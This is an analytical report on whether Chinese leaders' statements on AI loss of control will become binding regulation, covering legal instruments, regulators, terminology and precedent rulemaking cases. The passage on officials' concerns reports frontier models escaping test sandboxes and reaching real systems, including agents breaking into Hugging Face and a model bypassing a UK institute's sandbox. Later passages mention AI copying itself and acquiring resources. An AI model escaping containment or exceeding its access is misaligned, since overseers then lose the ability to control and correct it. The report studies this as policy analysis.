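# Will Chinese leaders' statements on AI risk become binding regulation, and of what kind?

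## The question, and how a Chinese statement can become a rule

China governs artificial intelligence mainly through ministry rules and technical standards. Since 2021, regulators have added these for one kind of product at a time: recommendation feeds, deepfakes, chatbots and AI companions. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and data, wrote most of the rules, and most of them concern what an AI product shows to the public. The country's leaders now also speak of a different danger, loss of control (*shikong*), in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it.

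In his July 2026 *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures "to forestall loss of control". Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national law devoted to AI in early November, and that officials had promised to speed one up.

Will China adopt binding rules on severe AI risk, meaning loss of control and misuse on the scale of a biological weapon or a crippling cyberattack? If it does, which instrument will it use, which regulator will be in charge, and whom or what will the rule cover? The rule could be a sentence in a national law that tells the state to watch for risks, a test that every chatbot must pass before launch, or a ban on sending certain models abroad. Only some of these would address the danger Xi warned about. For instance,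 the 2023 generative AI measures exempt research that isn't made available to the public, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, so a stricter test under those measures would miss a dangerous model that its developer runs only in-house.

### From speech to statute

Xi plays a smaller part in rulemaking than outsiders often assume. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traced the origins of China's first three regulations on algorithms and AI and found that Xi set broad goals, while scholars, think tanks, companies and ministries debated the contents. When Xi takes personal charge of a subject, policy tends to take a hard line with little compromise. The AI rules did not fit that pattern. However, all three regulations dealt with online content and predate the July 2026 speech. Top leaders may pay closer attention to loss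 of control than they did to deepfakes.

The first step came two weeks after the speech, when Jiang Yi, spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body, promised to speed up AI legislation and build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response (Tang, 2026, *AI-related industries maintain over 30% growth in H1*). The remarks follow Xi's list almost item by item. They create no duty for any company, but they do suggest that a powerful ministry has taken the list as an instruction, or wants to look as if it has.

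Several kinds of document lie between an echo and an enforceable duty. The table gives them in roughly rising order of legal force.

| Form | Who issues it | Does it bind companies? | Possible penalty | Usual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or readout | Top leader, Politburo, Premier | No | None for companies | Immediate |
| Party decision | Central Committee | No; it binds Party members and officials | Party discipline | Months of drafting |
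| Plan | State Council, legislature, ministries | No; it directs officials | None for companies | Yearly or five-yearly |
| Framework | Standards committee or expert body | No | None | About a year per version |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Only if a rule or regulator makes it a condition | Refusal of a filing, where it is a condition | One to two years |
| Departmental rule | One or more ministries or regulators | Yes | Warning, small fine, refusal of a filing; more by way of an existing law | Four to ten months from draft to final text |
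| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration or State Council | Yes | Ban on sale or supply; fines under other laws | One to two years |
| State Council regulation | State Council; the Premier signs | Yes | Large fines, loss of licence | Often several years |
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Yes | Any, up to detention | Six to fourteen months in the legislature, after drafting |

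Party decisions seldom specify which policy instrument to use. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, in People's Daily, reports that in October 2025 the Central Committee called for better "laws, regulations, policies, standards and ethical norms" on AI. Officials could comply with that about as well by publishing a voluntary standard as by drafting a statute.

A legislative plan can commit the government to some laws more firmly than others. In its 2026 plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed 14 draft laws to submit to the legislature and named the ministry that must write each one. National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) gives a translation. None of the 14 is an AI law. In the preface, the State Council promises to accelerate "comprehensive legislation" on AI but doesn't say who will draft it.

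Departmental rules are the quickest form of binding regulation. By the dates in Sheehan's paper, the CAC and its partner ministries took four months to go from public draft to final text on recommendation algorithms in 2021, and ten months on deepfakes in 2022. But under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry can create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines on its own authority. A 2021 State Council notice sets the normal cap on those fines at 100,000 yuan (roughly 14,000 US dollars), which is negligible for a large AI developer. Ministries therefore rely on heavier penalties in existing laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

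Mandatory standards don't fit neatly into the order, because they are technical documents that get their legal force from a separate Standardization Law. In practice, they tend to supply the detail for a rule. For example, when the CAC required labels on AI-generated content from September 2025, a mandatory standard specified how to make the labels.

The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily, 2023) lets the State Council issue regulations to carry out a law or to exercise its own constitutional powers. The legislature can also authorise it to try out rules that a law will later replace, which might suit a technology that lawmakers are not yet ready to legislate on. Regulations can take years to issue. The CAC published a draft of the network data regulation in November 2021, and the Premier signed the regulation in September 2024.

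The NPC Standing Committee passes most national laws, meeting between the yearly sessions of the full National People's Congress. A bill normally goes through three reviews, typically over six to fourteen months, according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. At that pace, a bill first reviewed in January 2027 would pass between July 2027 and March 2028. Two reviews are enough when the parties largely agree, and one can be enough in an emergency. If wide disagreement holds a bill up for two years, the Legislation Law lets the Standing Committee's leaders end its deliberation. After a law takes effect, ministries normally have a year to write any supporting regulations it requires, so a broad AI law could pass well before its duties became specific.

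Amending an existing law is a shorter process than passing a new one. A partial amendment can pass after one review if there is basic consensus on it. The Standing Committee added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. In November 2026 it changed 15 laws in a single decision, including the Emergency Response Law, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Duties on AI emergencies could be added the same way, and anyone watching only for a law titled "AI law" would miss them.

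### Who would write the rule

Much depends on which body drafts the rules. So far the CAC has led. According to Sheehan, it brought the issues it favoured to the Central Committee, drafted the rules and then recruited other ministries to issue them jointly, which gave those ministries a stake in enforcement. But the CAC's expertise is in online content, and in 2023 Sheehan doubted that it would keep the lead once regulation moved on to subjects such as frontier research.

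The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and helps write its standards and ethics-review rules. It also supervises the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank whose engineers and policy analysts have worked closely with the CAC. The NDRC mainly handles investment and growth, but its officials announced in July 2026, and again in November, that work on AI legislation would speed up. A law that the NDRC helped shape would probably give a good deal of space to data, computing power and industrial support.

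Two other ministries matter for rules aimed at foreigners. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence and counter-espionage, and would have a say if Beijing began treating its best models as secrets.

Below the ministries, the national standards committee TC260 drafts most AI safety standards under the CAC's guidance. TC260 published the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version in September 2025. The framework has no legal force, though Legal 500 credits it with influencing later rules and standards.

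### Words that support opposite policies

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Depending on context, it can mean preventing accidents, protecting against hackers, or the political security of the state. Xi used several of these senses within a few minutes in his speech, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). He used *anquan* for what people need when algorithms take part in decisions, and again in the phrase for the "national security" concept that he accused unnamed countries of stretching. The official English version translates his call for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable as "safe, secure and controllable".

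A ministry that wants to prevent accidents can quote the word *anquan*, and so can one that wants to censor chatbots. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language, examined the standard against which companies test generative AI services. The standard lists 31 main *anquan* risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Companies must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The same analysis reports Sheehan's contrasting view that the vague term has begun to include the catastrophic risks that worry researchers abroad. The two claims can both be true, because the word's meaning can broaden in policy papers while the test that companies have to pass stays mostly political. The test is a better guide than the policy papers for forecasting binding rules.

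"Controllable" (*kekong*) is also used in two senses. Xi tied it to AI that remains "always under human control", which would support shutdown mechanisms or limits on how far an AI agent may act alone. Elsewhere in Chinese technology policy, it appears in the stock phrase *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable"), where it means freedom from foreign suppliers. Someone who reads it that way will want domestic chips and faster development. The State Council's 2026 plan allows both readings, since it lists supply chain security among the things AI legislation should protect.

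Chambers' *The Evolution and Imperatives of Artificial Intelligence Governance in China* treats "development and security" as the principle behind the whole system. Xi said in Chinese that China gives the two equal weight. The official English version says that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which reads as a safety pledge rather than a balance. Officials discussing an AI law invoke both goals. In March 2026, justice minister He Rong spoke of ensuring both when she announced research on AI legislation, and the stated aim, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), was to foster innovation. Jiang Yi borrowed Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily and, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*, promised quicker innovation, wider application and a quicker AI law in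 the same remarks.

Officials could cite that slogan to justify requiring a licence for every frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability of its time, or to justify exempting start-ups from any licence. Its appearance in a document is therefore weak evidence of the direction of policy.

### When a text binds

In this report, a rule is binding if it creates a legal duty that an authority can enforce with a penalty or by refusing permission. This test is a bit hard to apply in China, because texts with no legal force of their own can become conditions of doing business.

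The clearest case is filing, the procedure by which a company submits a public generative AI service to the regulator, with a security assessment, before launch. The standard with the 31 risks is a recommended one, which makes it formally voluntary. But China Media Project reports that a model must meet the CAC's standards to complete its filing, and it cannot legally launch without a filing. Legal 500 says more cautiously that regulators widely refer to recommended standards when they judge compliance. On either account, a company with a public chatbot takes a legal risk if it ignores the standard. The standard therefore meets the test for public chatbots but not for models that never leave the laboratory, for which it is only advice.

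Procurement has a weaker effect. A ministry or state-owned company can make a voluntary standard a condition of a tender. A supplier that does not meet it loses the contract but faces no legal penalty, and a developer with enough private customers can do without such contracts.

Informal instruction is the hardest to classify. Chinese regulators can summon executives or privately tell a company to delay a product. Sheehan mentions the best-known intervention from the top, Xi's decision to cancel the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised the government. That decision required no new law. Such an order can take effect overnight, but other companies cannot read it and the next official can drop it, so it is evidence of the state's power over developers but does not count as a binding rule.

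A high-ranking rule, conversely, can constrain companies very little. Article 20, the AI article that lawmakers added to the Cybersecurity Law, is part of a national law, the strongest form of rule. It requires the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500 notes that it contains no detailed compliance obligations, so developers have little or nothing in it to violate. At present, the recommended standard for chatbots constrains Chinese AI companies more than Article 20 does.

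## What the leaders have said

Before July 2026, Xi's fullest remarks on AI came from "collective study sessions" of the Politburo, the roughly two dozen officials at the top of the Party. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures on one subject, the members discuss it, and Xi gives a speech. Xinhua, the state news agency, then publishes a summary. Outsiders often never see the full speech, so most interpretations of Xi's views depend on what Xinhua's editors kept.

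### From a phrase to a paragraph

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, point out in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* that the leaders already wanted AI to be "safe, reliable, and controllable" at that time. Xi has used the same phrase since, so its appearance in a new speech is not a sign of new worry.

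In July 2024 the Central Committee, at its Third Plenum, called on the state to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". That goes a little beyond the 2018 phrase, because oversight requires someone to carry it out. The clause leaves open who that would be, and whether *anquan*, translated here as "safety", refers to accidents, hacking or politics.

The study session of 25 April 2025 was the first on AI since 2018. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" risks as well as opportunities, and asked for faster work on laws and for systems of technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Wagner and Zhou had not seen the leadership call AI risks unprecedented before. They also thought it unusual for a text at this level to give safety a whole paragraph instead of a sentence or two. But they found mechanisms like those Xi asked for in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a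 February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan, so he was at least partly endorsing work that officials had already begun.

It is much less clear what he feared. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted in the same collection that the summary contains nothing on large language models, agents or general-purpose AI. The invited lecturer, Zheng Nanning, became known for his work in computer vision, not in the kinds of system then advancing fastest.

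In October 2025, the Central Committee's Fourth Plenum issued recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The recommendations call for better AI laws and norms, but they are mostly about growth. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told People's Daily that the plan treats AI as a key driver of industrial upgrading and points to the need for a "supportive" legal environment. When Xi described the plan to foreign guests in July 2026, he talked about the opportunities it would bring them.

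The session of 30 January 2026 is the most awkward evidence in the series. Its subject was "future industries", which include quantum technology and nuclear fusion. In the summary, which CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* gives in Chinese and English, Xi only tells officials to "guard against related risks". On 1 June the Party journal Qiushi published the speech, Xi's *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). There Xi again asks for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and tells officials to prepare for new kinds of risk, such as technology slipping out of control (*jishu shikong*), ethical lapses and data misuse.

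Either Xinhua's editors cut those words in January or somebody added them before June. Either way, Xi may have talked about loss of control even if a summary doesn't mention it. That applies to the April 2025 session too, for which outsiders have only the summary.

In the January speech, Xi also warned against policies that come from many departments at once. He asked for central leadership and coordination between ministries, but did not pick a ministry to lead. Trivium China calculates in *Politburo gets marching orders for building "future industries"* (2026) that the current Politburo has given about a quarter of its study sessions to technology, compared with about 15% between 2018 and 2023. Its members evidently think the subject deserves their time, though most of those sessions are about building industries.

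### April 2025 and July 2026 compared

Xi gave the speech of 17 July 2026 in person and in public, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government released the full text in two languages. The table compares the speech's main clauses, from Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), with those of the April 2025 summary, as translated in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*.

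| Subject | April 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The Politburo, in private | Foreign leaders and delegates, in public |
| Description of the risk | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" | Various "inherent and secondary risks" |
| Laws | China must "hasten to formulate and improve" them | All countries should put them in place; China is "continuously improving" its own |
| Monitoring, early warning, emergency response | China must build them | All countries should build them |
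| Aim | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | The same, with AI "always under human control" |
| Misuse | No mention | Prevent "abuses and malicious use" |
| Loss of control | No mention | "Constantly refine measures to forestall" it |
| Other countries' security policies | No mention | Oppose "overstretching" national security |
| Chips and basic software | Concentrate effort on them and end dependence on foreigners | No mention |
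| Open-source AI | No mention | Encourage it |
| Global rules | A shared framework and standards, soon | A shared framework, soon |

On Chinese legislation, Xi's July 2026 statement is milder than his April 2025 one, although both call for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. In April 2025 he was telling Chinese officials what to do. In July 2026 he included these measures in four "observations" for all countries, and his wording was softer than the English version suggests. He used *tuidong goujian*, "promote the building of", which was officially translated as "put in place". About China itself, he said only that it was continuously improving its laws and policies.

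The occasion may partly explain that. A head of state inviting foreigners to join his country's system of governance has little reason to tell them its laws are inadequate. Two weeks later, the NDRC's spokesperson repeated most of the list as a domestic programme, so Chinese officials did not treat it only as advice for foreigners.

The new sentence on loss of control comes near the end, after the four observations. In Chinese, Xi says that the faster AI advances, the more precisely governments must judge the degree (*chidu*) of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control. A ministry worried about overregulation could quote the clause on precision as easily as one worried about runaway systems. "Improve" also implies that some measures already exist, so an official could argue that a new edition of existing guidance is enough.

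The phrase "inherent and secondary" (*neisheng* and *yansheng*) is new in Xi's remarks on AI, but it resembles specialists' vocabulary. The AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2025 has a category of "derivative" risks for effects on society, such as falling demand for labour, according to People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*. If Xi was borrowing from it, he would be concerned about both faults in the technology itself that no user causes ("inherent") and the social damage that follows from using it ("secondary").

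Safety is also more prominent in the speech. In the April 2025 summary, it fills the fifth of six paragraphs on Xi's remarks. In July it was the second of four points, and Xi returned to it in closing. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, considers this significant. In her experience, leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it dutifully along with other governance topics. She adds that Xi had also given AI safety more substantial attention at a national science and technology conference a few days earlier.

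The new position is a real change, though not all of the second point is about safety. Its last sentence is Xi's complaint about countries that stretch the idea of national security. *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), a short digest for foreign readers from the official news agency Xinhua, keeps that complaint and the phrase about human control but omits the laws, the monitoring and the loss of control. Its editors had to cut something, but they do not seem to have considered loss of control the main news.

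### What Xi wants AI to do

In April 2025 Xi said far more about development than about risk. His aim, in CSET's translation, was to "win superiority in the field of AI". He told the Politburo to face up to gaps in basic theory and core technology, and to concentrate effort on high-end chips and basic software. The policy tools he named were intellectual property, taxation, government procurement, access to facilities, finance, schooling and better evaluation of researchers. Ministries can start using most of these without a new law.

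Specialists disagree about what kind of superiority China is seeking. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, in DigiChina's 2025 collection, connects the passage on chips to American export controls and takes it as a sign that Xi has joined a contest for supremacy. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thinks China hopes to win by using AI across the economy rather than by being first to build artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at most mental work. If Loke is right, limits on a handful of the most advanced models would hinder Beijing's goals much less than limits on ordinary applications, whereas on Triolo's reading those models are the ones Beijing would least want to slow down.

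The January 2026 speech has the same balance. Xi asked for tax support, long-term investment, a social climate that tolerates failure, and regulation that keeps industries both lively and well managed. The warning about technology getting out of control takes up half a sentence in the last of his five points.

In Shanghai the emphasis moved from self-reliance to openness. Xi first said that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" and encourage open source and sharing. He put China's core smart-economy industries at more than 1 trillion yuan (roughly 140 billion US dollars) and mentioned the AI Plus initiative, the government's programme for spreading AI through the economy. He then promised developing countries that over five years China would offer 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional groupings and help 30 countries use an AI system for weather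 warnings. His remarks on safety included no numbers or dates.

In DigiChina's 2026 collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a policy research firm, finds the renewed support for open source notable. Chinese companies are under growing pressure to keep their best models closed, because training is expensive and a powerful model is riskier once anyone can download it. Xi still backed open release. A regulator who wanted to stop a company from publishing an open-weight model could cite his words on human control, but the company could cite his support for open release.

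### Two officials, two worries

In September 2026, two officials explained in more detail what they were afraid of.

At a press conference on 1 September, Wang Lihong, deputy head of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, set out five challenges: flaws inherent in the technology, control over models, AI agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony". Her remarks on control over models are the closest any Chinese official in this group of texts comes to describing the loss of control that concerns AI safety researchers. According to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*, she said that some frontier models had got past their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test them, and gained unauthorised access to real systems outside.

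She was referring to real incidents. In July, agents from the American developer OpenAI escaped and broke into the model repository Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sandbox at Britain's AI Security Institute. The second case makes it harder for Chinese regulators to treat escapes as an American problem.

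Wang also said that when AI moves from answering questions to carrying out tasks, the danger shifts from harmful content to autonomous action. This could matter for rules, because her agency built its system of filing and testing around content. However, her examples of agents are partly about ordinary hacking, where a human attacker is in control. She worries that attackers could take over OpenClaw, an agent with wide access to a user's computer, and use it to steal information.

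Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, described a broader and more familiar set of threats in a magazine that the CAC publishes. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wrote that hostile forces use generative AI to spread political rumours and threaten the country's "ideological security", and that foreign intelligence agencies use it to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information. He also warned that Chinese users send sensitive material abroad when they paste it into foreign AI products. Chen said AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, and he named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

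In nearly all of these examples, people use AI to cause harm. China Daily's account includes no case of a model acting against its developer. Wang and Chen both discuss cyberattacks and complain about foreign restrictions on technology. But a regulator who shared Wang's main worry would want to know whether a developer can contain its model during testing, while one who shared Chen's would start with security reviews, limits on foreign AI tools in sensitive work and tighter control of data.

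Chen nevertheless asked for the broader law. He wants specific legislation on AI research, development, application and oversight, and a supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warning. A law on research and development could cover models that a company runs only in-house, which the 2023 generative AI measures leave out. Although Chen appears less worried about runaway systems, he may therefore end up supporting a rule that would apply to them. The legislation could equally become a law on secrecy and foreign access that treats testing for dangerous behaviour as an afterthought or omits it.

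### What "loss of control" means

In DigiChina's 2026 collection, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, distinguishes "loss of control" from "controllability", an old theme in Chinese AI policy that can mean political control. "Loss of control" is new, and she thinks it probably refers to AI systems that misbehave. The July speech is the first time she knows of that Xi applied it to AI specifically.

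She is not convinced that Xi shares foreign researchers' concerns about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. His reference to "inherent" risks might suggest that he does, but an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leans towards a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. On that view, people could lose control gradually by handing decisions to machines that work exactly as designed, which a rule about shutdown mechanisms would not prevent.

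The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, interprets Xi's speech less cautiously. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) reports that Xi "warned that AI could escape human control", and treats the speech as one of many signs that China would cooperate. MIRI wants international limits on AI, so it has reason to hope China will cooperate, but its collection of older statements is still useful. In 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, called AI a possible "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to keep the ability to press a stop button. The idea was current in Chinese diplomacy well before Xi used the term in public.

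The term "loss of control" was also used in this sense at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The agency guided the first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024, which, as The Straits Times notes, raises the possibility that a future AI could obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A commentary on the agency's website described loss of control as a threat to human survival. Whoever drafted Xi's speech probably knew that Chinese specialists used the term this way. This is the strongest reason to think that Xi meant something similar, although it shows only that he could have meant it.

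Political control explains Xi's sentence less well, because the sentence concerns the speed of technical progress. The Party does want AI that stays within its political limits, and Chen's article is largely about that, but the Party has plenty of terms for ideological threats when it wants to name one. Xi also doesn't appear to regard AI mainly as a danger to censorship. CSET's introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, the summary of a November 2025 session on internet governance, concludes that he sees AI more as an aid to the Party's control online than as a threat to it. This supports the same reading, though one summary is thin evidence of what he thinks.

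Reports suggest that Beijing might restrict foreign access to Chinese models, and Arcesati can't tell whether this discussion comes from fear of unsafe systems or fear of leaking technology. Xi is unlikely to have meant leakage in the speech itself, because he spent his first observation urging countries to share. Some ministries could still have it in mind when they quote him.

The remaining explanation for the shift is diplomacy. Lu argues that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant matter while those models lagged behind. Now that the models are close to the best, she says, China gains credibility abroad by showing that it shares other countries' concerns. She leaves it open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic". The setting of Xi's speech supports her argument, since he was launching the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization.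 An analyst at the conference told Fortune (2026) that the speech signalled to developing countries that China can be a reliable partner. In the Chinese foreign ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026), Liu Bin presents the speech as a statement of China's position on global governance and invites every country to join the new organisation.

The January speech is the best evidence that the leaders' statements on AI risk are not purely diplomatic. Xi gave it to the Politburo behind closed doors, on a subject that had little to do with winning over foreigners, and the published version includes both *shikong* and the three systems. The Xinhua summary leaves open the possibility that an editor added the words later, but Qiushi is a journal for Party officials and would be an odd place for a message to foreign governments.

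Xi was probably referring to AI systems that people can no longer control, and he probably also found it useful to say so in front of foreign delegations. His motive matters more for predicting regulation than for interpreting his words. If the main aim is reputation abroad, an international declaration and some published guidance would serve it well, but a government that expects an accident in one of its own laboratories needs binding rules for its companies.

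### What the wording can establish

Officials at the CAC or the NDRC who want staff, money or a place on the agenda for work on runaway AI can now quote Xi in support, and colleagues who consider the subject far-fetched have to be more careful about saying so. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. He might have said this without Xi's speech, but the speech made it safer to say.

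The texts are also a fair guide to the leaders' priorities. Safety was a phrase in 2018, a paragraph in 2025 and one of four main points in 2026. Development also became more prominent. It still gets more space than safety, and all of the figures are about development.

The leaders' statements are a poor guide to timing. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 to "hasten" the making of laws, but the State Council's list of bills for 2026 did not include an AI law. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, took the April wording as a sign of imminent regulation, while Wagner and Zhou doubted that it would speed up standards bodies that already had detailed workplans. The word "promptly" in the Chinese text of July 2026 sets no deadline either.

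The leaders' statements also leave open which policy instrument China will use. In both 2025 and 2026, "laws and regulations" appears in a list with policies, application norms and ethical principles, much as in the Fourth Plenum's text. The state could meet Xi's request for "monitoring" by building a platform to watch for risks, which would require nothing of developers, or by obliging every developer to report dangerous behaviour within hours.

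In the published texts, Xi does not discuss enforcement. He does not name a regulator for loss of control, say how capable a model must be before a duty applies, or set a penalty for a company whose model escapes from a test.

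## What followed earlier statements: a comparison of cases

Since 2021 Chinese regulators have finished five sets of rules on AI products, each within ten months of the first public draft. Leaders spoke in favour of regulation before or during all five efforts. This is only limited evidence that Xi's July 2026 speech will lead to similar rules, because ministries had usually started work well before the leaders spoke, and Xi has also called for a specific law that has not been passed.

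### How an AI rule forms

Sheehan describes Chinese AI rulemaking as a funnel with four layers. It starts with a change, such as a new technology, business model or scandal. Officials interpret the change through Party ideology and Xi's stated priorities, which determine whether they treat it as a problem. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies then argue over what to do, and finally ministries negotiate the text. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers.

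*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows the rule on recommendation algorithms back to a magazine interview. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, said that his news app Toutiao, which picked stories for each reader by algorithm, did not need an editor-in-chief. People's Daily published a rebuttal the same month, and in September 2017 its website ran three attacks on such apps in three days. By April 2018 regulators had summoned the company's managers and ordered app stores to stop offering Toutiao for three weeks. In 2019 the CAC set up a technical committee under an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and issued two crude early rules. The Central Committee did not name both subjects until December 2020, in a long outline of legal work for the next five years. The CAC published its draft rule on recommendation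 algorithms eight months later.

That process began with worry about who chooses the news, but other people also influenced the rule. In September 2020 the magazine Renwu described how delivery companies' algorithms pushed riders to run red lights, causing a national outcry. Advisers who worked on the rule told Sheehan that this was why it protects workers. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), the antitrust authority, probably obtained the clause on unfair competition in exchange for co-signing.

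Companies had some influence too. In May 2020 Tencent's research institute proposed "deep synthesis" as a less alarming term than "deepfake", and the CAC later used it in the title of its rule on synthetic media. Tencent may have regretted proposing it, because the broader term also covered generated text and edited images.

The Cyberspace Administration of China can consult more than a hundred outside experts on a single rule. It circulates a draft among its own bureaus and then other ministries, publishes it for comment, and sends the revised text to the ministries again. A ministry that dislikes a proposal therefore has at least two chances to weaken it.

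### The cases side by side

Final texts are dated by signature or adoption, and months are rounded. Where the leaders had said nothing about the specific subject, the table gives the nearest general statement.

| Case | High-level statement | First draft | Final text | Months to final text, from statement / from draft | Instrument | What changed on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Central Committee outline, 7 Dec 2020 | 27 Aug 2021 | 31 Dec 2021 | 13 / 4 | Departmental rule | Antitrust clause added |
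| Synthetic media | Same outline | 28 Jan 2022 | 25 Nov 2022 | 24 / 10 | Departmental rule | Scope grew from deepfakes to most generated content before the draft |
| Generative AI | Politburo, 28 Apr 2023 | 11 Apr 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 2 / 3 | Departmental rule | Many duties softened |
| Labelling of AI content | Third Plenum, July 2024 (generative AI in general) | 14 Sept 2024 | 7 Mar 2025 | 8 / 6 | Ministry measures with a mandatory standard | Technical detail added to older duties |
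| Companion services | Fourth Plenum, Oct 2025 (AI laws in general) | 27 Dec 2025 | 10 Apr 2026 | 6 / 3 | Departmental rule | Narrower scope, stronger protection of children |
| Internet platforms: guidelines | Politburo, 11 Dec 2020 | 10 Nov 2020 | 7 Feb 2021 | 2 / 3 | Guidelines under the Anti-Monopoly Law | A shortcut for proving a monopoly dropped |
| Internet platforms: law | Same meeting | 2 Jan 2020 | 24 June 2022 | 18 / 30 | Amendment to a national law | Clause on data, algorithms and platform rules added |
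| Gene editing: crime | Meeting chaired by Xi, 24 July 2019 (research ethics) | 13 Oct 2020 | 26 Dec 2020 | 17 / 2 | Amendment to a national law | Clause added at the bill's second review |
| Gene editing: medical research | Same meeting | 26 Feb 2019 | 28 Sept 2025 | 74 / 79 | State Council regulation | Approval of clinical research relaxed to a filing |
| Property tax | Xi, 17 Aug 2021 | None published | None | None | Pilots authorised 23 Oct 2021 | Shelved in March 2022 |

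The five AI rules took effect on 1 March 2022, 10 January 2023, 15 August 2023, 1 September 2025 and 15 July 2026. Once the CAC publishes a draft, a final text usually follows within months. The wait for a draft is much harder to predict. Toutiao had been in trouble for more than four years before the CAC published a draft, but the draft on generative AI came out less than five months after ChatGPT.

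The first version of a rule also tends to lack detail. The CAC first required labels on deepfake video in 2019, widened the duty in 2022, clarified it through a technical standard in 2023 and made the details mandatory in 2025. A first binding rule on loss of control could likewise start out vague and become demanding later.

The companion rule is the most recent example of how a draft changes. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), regulators narrowed it from all human-like AI to services that offer continuous emotional interaction, with exceptions for tutoring and productivity tools. They dropped a requirement that a person take over the conversation when, for example, a user seemed suicidal. Instead, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. But they tightened the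 rules for children, banning virtual partners and family members for minors and requiring parental consent below the age of 14. Concordia AI had expected regulators to remove requirements that companies would find hard to meet at scale.

The CAC's December 2025 draft of that rule, which covers emotionally engaging chatbots, used the word *shikong* half a year before Xi's speech. Under Article 3, the state is to prevent "abuse and loss of control" (*lanyong shikong*) of companion services. Anyone searching future rules for the term will have to check whether it comes with a duty to contain a runaway system.

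### Generative AI, April to July 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC signed its rule on synthetic media. That rule already covered generated text, but its drafters had fake videos in mind, and it applied only to services delivered over the internet. On 11 April 2023 the CAC published a draft rule on generative AI, translated in full in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023). The final text differs from the draft in almost every article that would have been expensive or impossible to obey.

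| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: research, development and use of products, and services to the public | Art. 2: services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4: content must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4: providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
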